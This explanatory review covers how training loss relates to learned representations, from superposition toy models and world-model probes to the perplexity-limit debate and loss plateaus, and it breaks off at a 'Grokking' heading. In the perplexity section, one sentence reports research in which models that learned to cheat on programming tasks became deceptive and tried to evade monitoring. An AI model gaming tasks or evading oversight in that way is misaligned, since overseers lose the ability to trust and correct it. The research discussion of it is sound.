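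The mixing term can make the task easier. In a network with two inputs and one neuron, where only one input is active at a time, two solutions each give a loss of 1/12 without mixing. The neuron can compute one function exactly and ignore the other, or it can respond to both inputs and send half of any positive value to both outputs, so that each output is off by half the input.

Now suppose that *M* adds 0.2 times each input to the other's label. If the first input has a positive value *x*, the labels are *x* and 0.2*x*. A shared neuron that sends 0.6*x* to both outputs misses each label by 0.4*x*. If *x* is negative, the neuron outputs nothing and misses only the 0.2*x* in the second label. Positive and negative values each contribute a factor of 1/6, so the loss is

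(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²)/6 = 0.06

Ignoring one input now gives a higher loss than before, about 0.093. The shared neuron's single signal fits both labels better because the labels have become more alike, not because the neuron is better at computing two separate functions. The match with the trained network's 0.06 is a coincidence. The entries of the real matrix are much smaller than 0.2, so any such gain would have to come from many of them adding up.

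### Three tests of the mixing matrix

Bhagat and colleagues first varied the size of the mixing by replacing *M* with random matrices whose entries had a standard deviation between 0 and 0.08. As the standard deviation increased, the loss fell almost linearly, reached its lowest point at around 0.03, and then rose. The two-input example has the same pattern, with the lowest loss at a mixing strength of 1/3. Braun and colleagues' random directions happened to produce entries close to the best size. Jai and colleagues point out that Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions for unrelated reasons.

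When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, networks trained on rarely active inputs no longer beat the naive loss. But mixing might only have helped training find a good solution, which they say Braun and colleagues had suspected. To check, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then kept training it on clean labels, which contain only the ReLU. If the network had learned to compute all 100 functions well, it would have kept its advantage. Instead, the loss immediately rose to the naive level or above.

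The weights also suggested that the network was using the mixing matrix *M*. Each neuron mostly read from and wrote to the 50-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of *M* with positive eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are combinations of inputs that *M* reinforces. In the two-input example, the only such combination is the sum of the two inputs, which the shared neuron reads.

Bhagat and colleagues did not work out exactly how the network uses the matrix *M*. They built a set of weights by hand by factoring *M* into two smaller matrices, one of them without negative entries. The resulting network beat the naive loss over a range of mixing sizes, but it never did as well as the trained network and had fewer weights close to zero. The trained weights, multiplied together, correlated strongly with the entries of *M*, but the team could not explain the relationship quantitatively. Shi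 and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. The evidence that the advantage depends on mixing is still strong, because three different tests agree.

The reanalysis also explained why the solution had seemed insensitive to how often the inputs were active. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the activity level it was trained on. Jai and colleagues found that training with often-active inputs produces a different solution, in which the network computes about half of the functions with one neuron each and approximates the rest with a constant offset. The original comparison had therefore combined results from two kinds of network.

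### Why squared error does not favour superposition

With the mixing gone, the network didn't share its neurons among all 100 functions, although the sparse inputs might have suggested it would. The squared-error loss is a large part of the reason. Linda and Phil explain the problem in a 2026 forum post. Linda had trained networks to represent more small circuits than they had neurons, with noise in the input. The networks used close to the smallest possible number of neurons per circuit, although she had expected a compromise between limiting the noise and keeping the circuits distinguishable.

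The simplest example has three features and two neurons. Exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1, and the network reads all three back with a linear map. It can give two features a neuron each and ignore the third. The ignored feature is active a third of the time and causes a squared error of 1 when it is, so the expected loss is 1/3.

The other option is superposition, with the three features in directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½. If the readout multiplies everything by a scale *c*, the active feature reads as *c* and the other two read as −*c*/2. The total squared error is

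(1 − *c*)² + 2(*c*/2)² = 1 − 2*c* + (3/2)*c*²

This is lowest at *c* = 2/3, where it equals 1/3, the same as for ignoring a feature. The table adds a third option, in which two features share one neuron, and shows what happens if the loss uses the fourth power of each error instead of the square.

| Code | Errors | Expected squared error | Expected fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one feature | One error of 1, a third of the time | 1/3 | 1/3 |
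| Two features share a neuron | Two errors of 1/2, two-thirds of the time | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | Three errors of 1/3, every time | 1/3 | 1/27 |

Squared error is the same here for a few large errors as for many small ones, but the fourth-power loss is much lower for many small ones. Linda and Phil also saw this difference in training when they trained small linear networks five times with each of four losses. With one feature active, squared error gave no consistent arrangement, and some features ended up in nearly the same direction. The fourth-power loss kept the directions apart.

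With one active feature, Linda and Phil's calculations are exact for three features in two dimensions and for four features in three dimensions. They expect the tie to hold for other sizes but did not prove it. They also conjecture that, with one active feature, *every* code that uses all the neurons has the same squared error once the readout is tuned to that code. With several active features, their formulas are approximate, and they doubt that all codes tie exactly.

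The conjecture for one active feature is true, and its short proof uses the same calculation as a bound on linear readouts that Shi and colleagues review. With *T* features and *D* neurons, encoding the features and reading them back multiplies them by a *T* × *T* matrix of rank at most *D*. The expected squared error is the squared distance between this matrix and the identity matrix, divided by *T*. Because of the limit on rank, that squared distance is at least *T* − *D*, so the loss is at least (*T* − *D*)/*T*. Any code that uses all *D* neurons reaches this limit with its best readout, because the product is then a projection onto *D* dimensions. For three features and two neurons, the limit is 1/3.

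A similar limit applies to Braun and colleagues' network. The neurons' contribution to the 100 outputs is a linear function of 50 numbers, so it always lies in the same 50-dimensional subspace. If the labels are clean and one input is active at a time, no choice of weights can get the loss below 1/12. If several inputs can be active at once, each 1% of the time, this limit falls by less than 1%. A loss of 0.06 was therefore impossible on the intended task, so it must have come from something else in the labels.

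The tie breaks if the network applies a ReLU after the readout. In the example with three directions, the ReLU turns both unwanted values of −½ into zero, so with *c* = 1 the network recovers the active feature exactly. Elhage and colleagues' networks had such a ReLU and showed superposition even with a squared-error loss.

### Training with a fourth-power loss

A commenter on Jai and colleagues' post suggested a loss that penalises unusually large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. (Heimersheim also worked on the original network and the reanalysis.) They removed the residual connection, so the labels contained only ReLU(*x*ᵢ), and trained the 50 neurons to minimise the average fourth power of the error. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2% of the time.

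When trained on squared error for comparison, the same network learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. This result is more specific than a tie would suggest, probably because several inputs are often active together. If two inputs with values 0.6 and −0.6 share a neuron, they cancel and the neuron outputs zero, whereas a neuron with only the first input would get that input's function right.

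With the fourth-power loss, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the error across functions by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for a network that computes half of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. It was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and 0.031 for the one trained on the fourth-power loss. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similarly even errors, and the results barely changed across ten random seeds.

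In the trained weights, each input has strong positive connections, averaging 0.34, to a set of five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Its connections to the other neurons average −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but any two codewords share few neurons.

Suppose input A uses neurons 1 to 5 and input B uses neurons 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If A is active with a value of 1 and the readout averages over each codeword, output A is 1 and output B is 1/5, because only one of B's five neurons is active. The fourth power of 1/5 is 0.0016, so this leak adds very little to the loss compared with ignoring an input, which can add as much as 1. The real readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which corrects for some of the overlap. It also shrinks every active output to about 81% of its correct value, which reduces the leaks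 into the inactive outputs.

To test whether the codewords determine the output, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values produced by one input and moved them onto the neurons of another input's codeword, for every pair of inputs with codewords of the same length. The strongest output always belonged to the input whose codeword received the values, so it depends on which neurons are active and not on their exact values.

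They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and only three numbers: one weight for connections inside a codeword, one for all other connections, and a readout scale. The table shows the fourth-power loss of this and other versions relative to the trained network.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of five neurons with little overlap, three numbers | 1.12 |
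| Half of the functions computed, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half of the functions computed, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The designed codewords work as well as the learned ones, so it hardly matters which neurons belong to which input as long as the overlaps are small. The large gap between these networks and networks that compute only half of the functions is the main evidence that sharing neurons produces the low loss. The mixing term can't explain it, because removing the residual connection removed that term. Putting back the random directions in 1,000 dimensions, still without the residual connection, gave almost the same results.

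This success depends on how the loss weights errors. The limit on squared error still applies, so the new network's squared error, averaged over all 100 outputs, can't be noticeably lower than that of a network that ignores half of its inputs. The new network makes many small errors instead of a few large ones, which is an improvement only if large errors matter more.

Connections within a codeword vary in strength, and making them all equal raises the loss. Neurons in more codewords tend to have weaker connections, but this explains only about two-thirds of the variation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, and its errors were again spread fairly evenly, with a score of 0.06. They did not check whether it used codewords, and they have not yet tried networks with several layers.

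## Accurate predictors without the expected internal model

Braun and colleagues' toy network reached low loss because of an unplanned term in the labels. A model can also be accurate on the task its designer set, with correct labels and new data, and still lack the structure the designer hoped it would discover. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers tides and cannonballs. It would have been hard to tell the two theories apart from their predictions for the planets alone.

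### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned from ten million systems, each a list of the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals of a week or six months. On new solar systems, its predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99% of the variance, and it did much better than baselines that repeated a planet's last position or guessed its average one.

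In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines where everything goes next. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned to treat a sequence of positions in terms of its state. An ordinary probe could look for the state in the model's representation, but a probe can often read out several different descriptions of the data and can't tell which of them the model uses. They therefore tested how the model generalises from a little new data. Their method, the inductive-bias probe, has four steps:

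1. Invent a task whose correct output depends only on the state.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small dataset for that task, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
3. Record its predictions for inputs outside the dataset.
4. Repeat this with many invented tasks and check which inputs consistently get matching predictions.

The simplest case is a game in which a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Each invented task randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each position. If the model generalises by position, these two sequences should get the same prediction in every task, while sequences that end at positions 2 and 4 should often get different ones. One score measures how consistently the model gives the same output to inputs in the same state, and the other measures how well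 it gives different outputs to inputs in different states. A good result requires high scores on both, because a model that always outputs 1 would get a perfect first score without distinguishing any states.

The orbit tasks have continuous outputs, so Vafa and colleagues measured how well the prediction for one input matches the prediction for another:

*I*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = −min E[*ℓ*(*h*(*m*(*x*ᵢ)), *m*(*x*ⱼ))]

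Here *m* is the fine-tuned model, *ℓ* is the size of the mismatch, and E is the average over the invented tasks. The minimum is over a set of allowed adjustments *h*, although the orbit study allowed none. The study compared the results with those of an oracle, a model that receives the true state as its input. Across 100 invented tasks, the transformer's results were far from the oracle's. The transformer often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

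They also tried a task that Newton's law solves directly. The force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). None of the five contains both masses, and three leave out the distance altogether, although doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every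 time.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the model's predictions are erratic, that formula may just fit their errors. So the formulas are good evidence that the model had no stable law of force, but not that it had five laws.

Some of the failure may also come from the data. A light planet and a heavy one with the same starting position and velocity follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, because the sun's pull on each planet is proportional to the planet's mass. The positions therefore reveal a planet's mass only through the slight wobble of its sun. Jupiter moves our Sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), but the model received positions in steps of about 0.014 units. The model could hardly have learned the planets' masses, which the oracle received directly. But this doesn't explain why the formulas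 left out the distance, since the model's input contained the positions of both bodies.

The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict it. Using Newton's laws instead would not have lowered the loss. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, but with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture, an inductive bias the transformer lacked.

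### Othello boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to the counter game and to Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The Othello models receive only the list of moves, so the state is the board those moves produce. After training, the models' top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time in Othello and every time in the counter game. The table gives the probe's scores for two of the five architectures they tested, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM is an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. The untrained versions started from random weights and were trained only on the small fine-tuning datasets.

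| Model | Counter game: respects state | Counter game: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Learning to predict moves in the counter game clearly helped the LSTM generalise by position. The transformer got no better at respecting the board from learning to predict Othello moves, and it got worse at distinguishing one board from another. All five architectures became worse at distinguishing Othello boards, although four became better at respecting the board.

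Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The training loss depends only on predicting the next move, so confusing two boards with the same legal moves doesn't increase the loss at that step.

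Models that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as deciding which colour has more discs.

Other experiments on Othello support the opposite conclusion. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello moves and could read the board from its representation with a probe. When they edited the representation to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The chess model in the earlier sparse autoencoder experiments also represented its board accurately. So some predictors do model the world behind their data, at least well enough for the predictions they make.

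These results are compatible with those of the inductive-bias probe. The edits show that the transformer uses a representation of the board to choose legal moves, and the probe shows that a model may not rely on such a representation when it learns something else from a few examples. Using the representation to choose moves is enough for a good Othello player, but a model of planetary orbits that is meant to be useful for the rest of physics needs to rely on its representation when it learns new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also cite two studies, one of an Othello model and one of arithmetic in language models, that describe the internal calculation as a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that together give mostly correct answers.

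### Two networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied networks simple enough that a person can see what every neuron does. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image. Plotting a single neuron's activation at every pixel also produces an image, which shows what that neuron computes.

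Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and the software made slightly mutated copies of the networks that drew them. Over many rounds, this produced a skull, a butterfly and an apple, though no one had set them as targets. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The pictures looked the same, so a loss that compares pixels can't distinguish the bred networks from the trained ones.

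A weight sweep varies one weight step by step, keeping all the others fixed, and redraws the picture each time. In the bred skull network, some sweeps changed a recognisable part of the picture, for example by opening the mouth or closing an eye. Sweeps of the trained network mostly warped the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any part of it.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because information that belongs together is split between separate pieces, and entangled because pieces that ought to be independent affect one another. Suppose, for example, that a picture gets darker towards both sides, with a darkness of 2|*x*|, where *x* is the horizontal position measured from the middle. Network A computes |*x*| and multiplies it by a weight of 2. Network B uses one neuron for the right half, ReLU(*x*), and another for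 the left half, ReLU(−*x*), each with its own weight of 2. Both networks draw the same picture with zero loss. Changing network A's weight to 3 gives another symmetrical picture. Network B's picture is symmetrical only because its two weights happen to be equal, so changing one of them to 3 darkens only one side.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this gap in causal terms. A loss covers only the ordinary data, and two representations can be equivalent on all of that data but still disagree under an intervention.

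Kumar and colleagues use their hypothesis to challenge what they call representational optimism, the belief that a model's representation improves as the model gets bigger and better at its task. They suggest that fractured representations may make large models worse at generalising, creative work and learning new things without forgetting old ones. There are several reasons to be careful about extending the result that far.

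Picbreeder's way of finding networks favours those that do well in a weight sweep. A picture had descendants only if visitors liked some of its mutated copies, each made by changing a few of the network's weights. Over many generations, this favours networks in which small changes have attractive effects. Gradient descent on a single fixed picture does not select for this. The comparison between Picbreeder and gradient descent therefore shows that the way a network is found affects its internal representation, but not that gradient descent always produces poor representations.

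A network trained on a single picture also has little pressure to reuse anything, since it can draw the left eye and the right eye separately without penalty. A language model has to fit a huge amount of text with a limited number of weights, so storing the same fact many times uses up capacity it needs for other things. The transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied developed a representation of the board that affected its moves as a shared model of the game should. But the orbit model behaved much like a fractured network even though it had ten million solar systems to learn from, since the force law implied by its predictions changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. Only tests on large models can settle how common the problem is in them, and a weight sweep of a language model with billions of weights produces no picture for a person to inspect.

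### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Researchers can compare large models' performance more easily than their internal organisation. Models with the same pretraining loss (the loss on predicting missing words or the next word in a large body of text) can differ in how well they do on new tasks, which suggests that the loss alone does not determine how good a representation is. Liu and colleagues, whose spoiled language model appeared earlier, showed this in two other ways in 2022. When they compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones did better on new tasks. Models also kept improving on new tasks after the loss had stopped falling, an effect that occurs in other kinds of training too. The differences were clearest when the loss was near its lowest possible value, because it could hardly fall further and something else had to account for the differences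 between models.

In image classification, higher accuracy on the original task can come with features that are less useful for other tasks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained networks on ImageNet with a range of objectives. Many of the alternatives gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the standard loss, but linear probes on their features did substantially worse on other image datasets.

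Kornblith and colleagues traced this to how tightly the networks packed photos of the same class together. Packing photos of golden retrievers into one small region makes them easier to tell from other dogs, but it also removes differences between those photos, such as the dog's age or whether it is running, that another task might need. The effect was limited, since the networks differed only in their last few layers, and the choice of loss made little difference once they fine-tuned the whole network on the new task.

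The loss is still a useful guide to a model's abilities. Over a wide range of losses, models that predict text better are usually also better at most other tasks, and developers have relied on this for years when deciding how large a model to train. A large drop in loss nearly always brings new abilities, though two models with the same loss can have different ones. How far this general relationship can be trusted became a practical question in late 2026.

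### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity is another way of writing a language model's pretraining loss. Suppose the model reads a text of *n* tokens and gives the correct tokens the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ. Then

perplexity = exp[−(log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₙ) / *n*]

The expression inside the square brackets is the loss, also called the log-perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens each time.

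Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training a network to compress or predict a very large amount of data, and that the many other techniques mostly harness this intelligence. If so, prediction quality is a more basic measure than any test of particular skills. To help decide when AI development should slow down, Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

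OpenAI's figures support a link between loss and ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.) OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.70.

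Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster fall coincided with a year of exceptional results, so the loss seems to track something important.

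A week after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not propose a number or name anyone to enforce it.

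In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December and published its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss measures only the raw model that pretraining produces. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving science problems and writing working code, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss that the limit would use.

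Some of Kaplan's figures appear in 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the exchange. The capability score is an internal Anthropic index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, loss barely changed across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet while the score rose from 130 to 140. Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, using OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly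 all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The Chinese commentary cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and tried to evade monitoring. If Kaplan is right, a rule meant to make AI safer could push developers towards the riskier part of training.

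Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much ability can grow when perplexity stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each original pretrained model on text newer than its training data, then fitted a linear formula to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Using only log-perplexity and release date, the formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

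At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, holding perplexity constant would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if a limit made developers put all their effort into the stages it didn't cover.

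One complaint about OpenAI's graph is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their improvement. In the study, Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection of text. Some doubt remains because OpenAI's test set is small and its models haven't all tokenized text the same way.

Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, because it depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its best guess is right. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its average loss is 0.61. Another is right 75% of the time but always has 99% confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, which averages 1.16. At that confidence, it would have to be right about 87% of the time to match the first model's loss. *Perplexity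 Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives the general condition. It also proves that, for a certain class of transformers, if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that the same model predicts incorrectly.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that Pachocki had already acknowledged. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, they aren't tied to tests that determine what developers should do, they don't measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Liu and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible loss for their artificial text, but no one can do that for ordinary text or code, so no one can know how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove.

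Larsen and colleagues disagree with Pachocki's emphasis on pretraining. They think it plausible that further training could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also worry that companies under a limit would accumulate better training methods without using them, and that a company could then apply them all at once if it broke the agreement or the limit ended.

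Developers could also manipulate the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, even though it may otherwise be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary design choices, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. A company trying to stay within the limit would have a reason to look for capable models with high loss. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity because it would gain time and could be improved later, and they would support it more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of better training methods.

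## Features learned while the loss stays flat

In some networks, the features improve for thousands of steps while the loss barely changes. In a mild case, Liu and colleagues' language models kept getting better at new tasks after their loss had levelled off. Anyone who judged such a run by its loss would think the network had stopped learning.

### Hidden progress on parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which each input is a string of random bits, either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them, such as the 3rd, 17th and 40th out of 50. The network has to find out which bits matter, and there are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50. A rule that uses only two of the three right bits predicts the label no better than a coin toss, because the remaining bit flips the answer half the time. Many kinds of network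 learned such tasks, but most did no better than guessing for a long stretch of training and then improved sharply.

Training is probably not a random search while the loss stays flat, although it looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. The time a run took also depended mostly on its initial weights, and much less on which examples it was trained on.

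Barak and colleagues explain that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start. For example, take five bits, two of which determine the label, and a single ReLU neuron whose five weights all start at 1. If the neuron is trained to correlate its output with the label, the first step on average raises each relevant weight by 3/16 of the step size and lowers each of the others by 1/16. The neuron still can't compute the label, but its weights are already larger on the relevant bits. With longer strings the difference is smaller, so it takes many steps to build up.

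In full-sized networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained on noise. They also proved that a simplified network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all the time before it solves the task.

Gopalani and Hu (2025) later tested whether hidden progress affects how long the plateau lasts. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, they trained a small transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Attention sets how much each position in a transformer draws on earlier ones, and the right pattern is known here because each sum needs only its own two numbers. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly moved while the share of attention on the right positions rose. The network learned faster when they multiplied the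 attention on those positions by 10 from the start, and the plateau lasted longer when they halved it.

Other parts of the representation got worse at first. In about the first 50 steps, the codes at different positions became almost parallel, with a cosine of about 0.95, and they separated again only as the attention improved. Gopalani and Hu found the same partial collapse early in the training of Pythia and of OLMo, another family of open language models.

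In large language models the loss usually falls smoothly, but the curve doesn't show which skills the model is learning. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple skills in models of 410 million to 13 billion weights and found that the skills appeared in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.81 across pairs of models. It also used the models' representations to predict how accuracy on new combinations of these skills would change during training, and these predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance.

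### Polar updates

The optimizer itself can also cause a plateau. In ordinary gradient descent, the size of each step is proportional to the gradient, so the steps shrink as the network approaches a minimum. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied an optimizer whose steps don't shrink. (This is not the Kumar of the Picbreeder study.) It is an exact version of Muon, which updates a whole matrix of weights *W* at once:

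*W* ← *W* − *η* Polar(*G*)

where *G* is the gradient and *η* is the step size. Any matrix stretches space by certain amounts along certain perpendicular directions. Polar(*G*) keeps the directions of *G* but sets every nonzero stretch to 1. If *G* is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.01, for example, Polar(*G*) has entries 1 and 1. The length of a step therefore depends on how many directions the gradient has, and not on how large it is.

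For a single column of weights, the polar update is the gradient divided by its length. Suppose a network has one weight *w*, the loss is *w*², and the step size is 0.3. Starting at 0.15, *w* alternates between 0.15 and −0.15 forever, and the loss stays at 0.0225. Now add a second weight *v*, starting at 1, so that the loss is *w*² + 0.001*v*². The first weight keeps alternating while *v* shrinks by about 0.2% per step. After 1,000 steps, *v* has fallen to about 0.14, but the loss has fallen by only 4%, so the loss curve looks flat even though most of the error in *v* is gone.

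To measure features separately from the loss, Kumar used the average gradient outer product (AGOP). For a network *f* and inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is the matrix

(1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ

where ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) is how much the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. If *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ and the network ignores *x*₂, this gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, and the matrix has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its leading direction is then the first input. In general, the leading directions are the ones that affect the network's output most.

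The labels in Kumar's experiments came from a teacher, a fixed network that depends on only a few directions of its input. The intended property is that the leading directions of the trained network span the same space as the teacher's. Kumar proves that the two spaces can match exactly while the loss stays within 1% of its starting value. The first drop in the loss that the proof guarantees, equal to 3% of the variance of the labels, takes more than 60 times as many training steps as the match.

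The theorem has demanding conditions. The student has one hidden layer with infinitely many neurons, the inputs are Gaussian and have at least 64 dimensions for every teacher direction, and the initial weights are large compared with the steps. The student's output weights are also fixed at a very small value. This largely explains the flat loss, because the student's output is nearly constant at first, whatever features it has. In ordinary gradient descent, small output weights would also shrink the gradient and slow feature learning. A polar update discards the gradient's size, so small output weights don't slow the learning. The plateau in the theorem therefore doesn't depend on weights jumping back and forth, unlike the plateau in the example above.

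The experiments with finite networks do show such oscillation. Kumar trained students on 33 teacher configurations, with step sizes close to the largest stable value. The loss alternated between two levels for thousands of steps, and in some runs their average rose, while the student's leading directions kept turning towards the teacher's. The worst-matched direction was still improving in the second half of training in 29 of the 33 configurations. In three configurations with at least 16 teacher directions, the student never properly learned that direction.

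To check that the learned directions were useful, Kumar restricted the hidden weights to the student's own leading directions and refitted the output weights. On the six clearest configurations, the loss during training was 5 to 11 times the loss after the refit. The restriction also changes the features, so the result doesn't prove that badly fitted output weights alone kept the loss high.

Kumar produced the plateau in deeper students by freezing every layer after the first. In almost all runs, the average loss stayed within 5% while the first layer's features improved. When Kumar unfroze the later layers, the loss fell.

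It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kumar computed each update from the whole dataset, with an exact polar factor and no momentum (a running average of past gradients). Muon as normally used approximates the polar factor and adds momentum, and both changes disrupted the effect in the deeper students. Results for transformers and image networks are still limited. On the simplest linear problems, plain gradient descent reached zero loss, so the plateau there came from the optimizer, not the task.

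### Grokking

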